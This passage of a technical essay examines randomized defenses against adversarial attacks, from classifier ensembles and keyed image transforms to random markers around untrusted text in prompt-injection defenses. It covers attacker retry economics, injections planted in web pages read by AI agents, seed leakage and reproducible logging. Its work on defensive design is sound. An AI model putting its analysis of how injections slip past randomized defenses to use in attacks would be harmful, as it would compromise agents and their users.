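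The new attack targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. For one type of network, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the old attack to 40.7% under the new one. The resistant classifier alone was 45.7% accurate, so adding the second classifier had made the defense worse. The same happened with four other types of network and on three other sets of images. The result also shows a limitation of expectation over transformation, because the input with the highest average loss isn't always the one that succeeds most often.

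*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for mixtures of classifiers to be useful. It also points out an advantage of random choice unrelated to secrecy, since running one randomly chosen classifier takes less computation than running all of them and combining their answers.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that in problems with two classes, for any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier may not be one of those in the mixture, but the paper describes where to look for it in several common cases. In the example of the three points on a line, flipping a coin between two classifiers reduced the risk from 1 to 3/4, but a classifier that always answers −1 has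 a risk of only 1/2, because it is right about half of the data and no attack can change its answer. Such a classifier is useless in practice, but it shows that the coin helped only because the choice of classifiers was limited.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the theory has covered only two classes, and conclude that randomization can be crucial when there are more. A chatbot has far more than two possible answers, so the two-class theorem alone is a poor reason to give up random draws.

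### Limiting the number of tries

The other way to weaken a persistent attacker is to limit N, the number of attempts. To keep the total chance of success below 5%, a defender can allow five attempts if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, or about 500 if p is 0.01%. A limit is therefore practical only when nearly every attempt already fails.

Random answers may also mean that an attacker needs more tries, because they make it harder to tell whether a change to the input helped. In experiments on images, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that randomization could work against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but did not stop those who knew the defense and all the classifier's parameters. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness helps against attacks that rely only on queries.

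A limit on guesses is hard to enforce. Shacham and colleagues considered a monitor that reacts to crashing processes. If it acts after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and find a fixed 16-bit offset in about two and a half days on average. If it shuts the server down, anyone who can cause a crash can take the service offline. If it blocks the attacker's address, the attacker can use a network of hijacked computers, each connecting only once.

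A chatbot provider can count requests per account, but an attacker can open many accounts. Someone who plants an injection in a web page doesn't need an account. Each visit by an AI agent gives the attacker another try, and the visits come from ordinary users whom the provider has no reason to block.

### Long-lived keys in image classifiers

Some image classifiers instead keep one secret for as long as they are in use. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed shuffling the pixels of every image in a secret order before classifying it. The order is the key, and the classifier learns from images shuffled the same way. They assumed that each installation would have its own key, so every self-driving car, for example, would have a different classifier, and an attacker who learned one car's key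 could not use it on another car.

Shuffling a whole image destroys much of the information about which pixels are next to each other, which hurts accuracy on more complex pictures. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) therefore applies the key within small blocks, by shuffling pixels, inverting some of their values or encrypting them. The best version was 92.30% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under a standard attack by someone who knew the design and the classifier's weights but had to guess the key.

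They argued that their key met both usual conditions for a good secret, because a defender could replace it by retraining the model and an attacker could not extract it. But retraining an image classifier is slower than drawing a new number, so the key is likely to stay in use for a long time.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) attacked a defense that shuffles pixels with a secret key, without obtaining the key. They used only the classifier's weights and training images to train a substitute for the secret transformation, then attacked the classifier through it. Accuracy fell to 0%, whereas other attacks that didn't use the key had left it at 69% in one of the two settings tested. Because the classifier had learned from images transformed with the key, its weights contained enough information to build a substitute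 that worked as well as the key for the attacker.

Rusu and colleagues proposed a different keyed defense with a fixed 64-bit seed. They tried 100,000 wrong keys, and the classifier's accuracy averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%, compared with 93% for the correct key. Guessing the key was therefore impractical, but attacks that didn't need it still reduced accuracy to 35%. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that the defense was robust.

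*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defense. The new version retrains only the first and last parts of the network for each key, so replacing a key takes less training. It can also hold several keys and pick one at random for each image. This random choice made little difference in the paper's tests. Against an attacker who had trained a copy with a guessed key, accuracy was 70.65% with one key and 70.05% with five. A choice among five keys adds at most 2.3 bits of randomness. The attacker in these tests did not have the secret parts of the network, so the work doesn't show how the defense would hold up if all its weights leaked.

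### Which attackers favor fresh draws

Fresh draws are better against an attacker who can learn from earlier tries and wants many successes. Suppose each of the attacker's prompts works on 1% of draws, independently of the others, and the attacker can send 1,000 requests. With fresh draws, about 10 requests succeed. With a fixed draw, the attacker can try different prompts until one works, which takes 100 tries on average, and then reuse that prompt successfully about 900 times. Other people can use it too until the defender changes the draw.

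Markers around untrusted text should nearly always be new for each request. A leaked marker is then useless once the request ends, and if markers are long enough, repeated guessing adds almost nothing to the risk. An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed with an injection that ignores the marker, but reusing the same marker would not prevent that.

Fixed draws are better against an attacker who needs only one success and has few different inputs to try. For example, an attacker who plants an injection in a web page may never find out whether it worked. Suppose 100 agents read the page and the injection succeeds on 1% of draws. With fresh draws, there is a 63% chance that it succeeds against at least one agent. If all the agents share one fixed draw, there is a 99% chance that it fails against all of them and a 1% chance that it succeeds against all 100. On average, one agent is compromised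 in either case. A defender who must avoid even a single breach would prefer the fixed draw, while one who fears a mass compromise would prefer fresh ones. The fixed draw loses this advantage if the attacker can see the results and revise the page, because a version that works against one agent will then work against them all.

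## Reproducible tests and unpredictable defenses

Fresh draws make incidents harder to investigate. Suppose an injection gets past a randomized defense once in 100 tries. An investigator who runs the same page through the same system will probably see the defense work, because the new draw differs from the one that failed. If the operator had kept the seed, the investigator could recompute the old draw, but anyone else who obtained the seed might be able to compute later draws.

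Whether this conflict is real depends on what the investigator, or anyone else testing the defense, wants to do:

- **Repeating a statistical result** means running the same test with new draws and getting about the same success rate. This requires the distribution and the number of runs, but no seed.
- **Repeating one run exactly** means getting the same output again, bit for bit. This requires the draw from that run.
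- **Predicting a future run** requires a draw that the defender has not used yet.

A defender only needs to stop attackers from predicting the random draws that the defense will use. If the draws are independent, old ones don't help an attacker predict new ones, so an operator can safely release the old ones. Releasing them becomes risky when the same seed produces both old and new draws, or when an old draw is still in use.

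Repeating a test exactly adds little to an estimate of a success rate. If an attack succeeds in 50 of 1,000 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%, and a second laboratory should usually get a rate within two percentage points of the first. With the original seed, the second laboratory could get exactly 50 successes again, but that would mainly confirm that it had installed the same software.

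*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who trains the same network many times. Most runs reach an accuracy of 91% to 94%, but one reaches only 74%. The order of the data, the starting weights or a random step in training could have caused the low accuracy, and the researcher can't isolate the cause without repeating that run.

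### The case for testing a deterministic version

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness makes defenses harder to evaluate. It obscures whether the model's loss changes smoothly with the input, weakens the query-only attacks that evaluators use to detect misleading gradients, and often forces evaluators to write a special attack for each defense. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a deterministic version alongside the randomized one.

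The deterministic version isn't always a good substitute for the randomized defense. For a defense that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with an energy-based model, fixed and fresh noise gave nearly identical robustness. But DiffPure was 21 percentage points less accurate with fixed noise, though perhaps only because the attack on the randomized version was too weak. Lucas and colleagues suggest that if a query-only attack works better on the deterministic version, randomness may have hidden a weakness.

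They also propose a test for deterministic defenses, called Subspace Grid-sweep:

1. Take an image and choose between one and six perpendicular directions in which to change it. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 directions in all.
2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the allowed changes in those directions and try every point.
3. Try as many random points, in case the grid misses something.
4. Run an ordinary gradient attack limited to the same directions.
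5. Compare the results. If the gradient attack misses adversarial images that the other searches find, the defense is probably hiding them instead of removing them.

They tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. The table shows the share of vulnerable images each search found, out of all those found by at least one search.

| Search | Undefended model | Defended model |
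|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| Gradient attack, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| Gradient attack, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| Gradient attack, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

On the defended model, the grid and the gradient attack differed most with six directions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and the gradient attack with 20 starts found 83% of them.

A deterministic defense needs only one evaluation per grid point. Six directions with nine positions each give up to 531,441 points per image, so averaging a randomized defense over 100 draws per point would take up to 53 million evaluations.

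The test can expose misleading gradients, but it can't show that a defense is robust, because it leaves nearly all of the 3,072 directions unexplored. The published example also doesn't include a deterministic version of a randomized defense, the case that matters most to the argument. Prompts are made of discrete characters, so the grid has no direct equivalent for them.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, accepts only models with a "fully deterministic forward pass," meaning that the same image always gives the same output. The paper gives several reasons for excluding randomized classifiers: averaging over the randomness may not be enough to find the best attack, random outputs add noise to the attacker's gradient estimates, and accuracy under attack needs a different definition when the answer can change between runs.

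The rule is meant to keep comparisons fair, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomization can improve robustness and make certificates possible. They admit that the rule may bias their ranking, and promise to lift it if a reliable standard test for randomized defenses appears. The rule seems reasonable for a ranking, since loose tests have often made these defenses look stronger than they were, but it is not a reason to ban random draws from working systems.

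### One seed, different numbers

An operator who keeps the seed may still be unable to replay a run. Bertrand and colleagues seeded the Mersenne Twister with 42 in several Python libraries and compared the results with the original program. They then loaded the original program's complete internal state into each library. The table shows the first random fraction from each test.

| Software | Seed 42 | Complete state |
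|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| Python's random module | 0.63943 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, older interface | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, newer interface | 0.54199 | 0.37454 |
| PyTorch | 0.88227 | 0.88227 |

The generator's state has 624 numbers, and the libraries expand a short seed into those numbers in different ways. Loading the complete state avoids that problem, but PyTorch also converts the generator's output into fractions using 24 bits instead of 32. On graphics processors, PyTorch uses the Philox generator and lets users access only part of its state, so Bertrand and colleagues couldn't reproduce the reference sequence there.

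A log entry that contains only "seed 42" is poor evidence of what a defense did. The operator would also need to record the library, its version and every earlier call to the generator. Recording the draw itself, such as the separator or the list of changed characters, is simpler and more reliable. Differences between libraries don't hinder an attacker much, since anyone can install the library the defense uses.

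### When the model does not repeat itself

A language model adds further sources of variation. Extending the earlier notation, we can write the system's answer as f(x; r, s, b), where r is the defense's draw, s is the randomness used to choose each word, and b is the conditions on the server. Replaying an answer exactly requires the same r, s and b.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes s, because the model then always picks the likeliest token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that public model interfaces still give varying answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it traces this mainly to the changing load on the server. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total,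 which is occasionally enough to change a word.

The remedy is batch invariance, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output regardless of which other requests share its batch. It can slow inference considerably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second. Adding one request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch through slower code, which reduced the rate to about 415.

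Newer designs try to avoid that penalty. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed and, only for requests that need determinism, checking the output and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary and relies on scheduling instead. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference, partly because it rules out some optimizations. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, and the question is which parts need it and what must be given up to get it.

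Customers of commercial models have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed option that gives "(mostly) deterministic" answers and a fingerprint that shows when the system behind the model has changed. Microsoft promises only a best effort in its *reproducible output* documentation and says longer answers are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be retiring the option. A user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the option as deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and missing from the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page recommends for new projects.

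Making the model deterministic doesn't reveal the defense's random draw. An operator can fix s and b, keep choosing r unpredictably, and replay a run later by supplying the recorded r. Variation caused by server load is a poor substitute for a secret draw because its distribution is unknown and an attacker can influence it by sending requests.

Seed options need more care when a defense gets some of its randomness from the model's sampling. In SemanticSmooth, a model rewrites the prompt, and the words it samples are part of the defense's random draw. If users could set the seed for those rewriting calls, attackers could choose part of that draw.

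### A seed that Linux has to share

Ordinary software has had a very similar conflict. The Linux kernel keeps its data in structures, which are groups of fields in a set order, and some attacks require knowing where each field is. The compiler add-on in Cook's *gcc-plugins* (2017) shuffles the fields of selected structures when someone builds the kernel. All copies of a build share the 256-bit seed that determines every layout, so this is a fixed draw.

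Outside developers write kernel modules, such as device drivers, which must use the same layouts as the kernel. A company that builds a kernel for its own use can keep the seed private, but the makers of a Linux distribution have to publish it so that others can build modules. Cook argued that the shuffling still had some value because attackers would have to keep track of every build. Another developer, James Morris, called that "a pretty low bar for an attacker," and van Riel (2017), in *Introduce struct layout randomization plugin*, agreed that users of distribution kernels were unlikely to benefit much.

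Investigators need the layouts too. *Kernel hardening options*, the setting's description in the kernel source, warns that forensic tools such as Volatility won't work unless someone has kept the files from the build. It also says not to make the seed file public, because anyone who has it can determine the layouts.

Auditors have a third use for the seed. If independent builders can produce identical kernels from the same source code, they can check that nobody has tampered with the official build. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* page therefore tells builders to generate the seed in advance and use it for every build. A reader's comment on LWN (2017) suggests computing the seed from a hash of the source archive. That would make builds repeatable, but anyone could compute the seed from the public source code.

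The kernel's developers handle module signing keys differently, because publishing the private key would defeat the purpose of the signatures. The Linux kernel documentation instead suggests publishing the finished signatures, which don't reveal the key and which other builders can attach to their own copies of the modules. Similarly, after a separator's only use, an operator can give investigators the separator but not the key that produced it. Publishing a structure layout is different because the running kernel still uses that layout.

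### Replaying old draws without revealing new ones

Operators can make a randomized defense easier to check in several ways, which differ in who can still predict the random draws used on real requests.

| Remedy | What others can repeat | Who can predict production draws |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production generators | Test runs | Nobody, unless a test seed ends up in production |
| Success rates with confidence intervals | The statistical result | Nobody |
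| Restricted log of used draws | Any logged run | Nobody, if the draws are independent and used once |
| Restricted log of seeds | Any run from those seeds | Anyone who can read the log while a seed is in use |
| Disclosure after use | Past runs | Nobody, if the operator has retired the seed |
| Draws computed from a secret key | Any run, with the key | Anyone who has the key |

Holohan built separate random number generators for testing and production into diffprivlib. The library uses an ordinary repeatable generator if the user supplies a seed and a cryptographic source otherwise, so a user who forgets about seeds gets the safer option. Tests with one generator can't detect a fault in the other, so the production generator's output also needs statistical checks. Holohan's work doesn't cover language model defenses.

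Researchers testing language model defenses already commonly report rates over many draws, as Pratap and colleagues did. Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a defense stops an attack in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the Nag Factor can matter even when a defense never fails in testing.

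After an incident, the most direct help is a log of the random draws that the defense used. A commenter on LWN says it is safe to store the kernel's seed in a protected file, since an attacker who can read that file has basically won already. This argument is less convincing for an online service, where operators often copy logs to other systems, so logging the draws is safer than logging the seed.

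An operator can safely publish random draws after using them only if the draws don't reveal the generator's state, which rules out the Mersenne Twister. Before publishing a seed, the operator has to switch to a new one, even with a cryptographic generator.

Auditors may also want proof that the operator disclosed the real seed, not one picked afterward to make the defense look good. The operator can prove this by publishing a hash of the seed in advance. Cook's add-on already puts such a hash into each module's version string, to match modules with kernels. The seed must be long and random, because anyone could find a 32-bit seed before the operator discloses it by hashing every possible value.

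The operator can compute the draws from a secret key instead of storing them. A keyed hash such as HMAC-SHA256 combines the key with each request's number, so the operator can later recompute any draw from its number. AES in counter mode would also work, since it needs only a key and a counter.

The function that combines the key and the number has to be cryptographic. Cook's add-on mixes one master seed with each structure's name and feeds the result to a general-purpose generator, so someone who learned enough layouts might be able to work out the master seed and from it all the other layouts.

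When draws are computed from a key, an auditor who receives the key can replay old draws and also predict future ones. The operator can avoid this by handing over only the relevant draws, or by using a separate random key for each day and releasing only the key for the day being audited, once it is out of use. FATH, which computes its tags from a key, shows that keyed draws can work in a language model defense. Wang and colleagues tested whether injections got past it, but they did not test whether an outsider could replay a run without learning how to predict the next.
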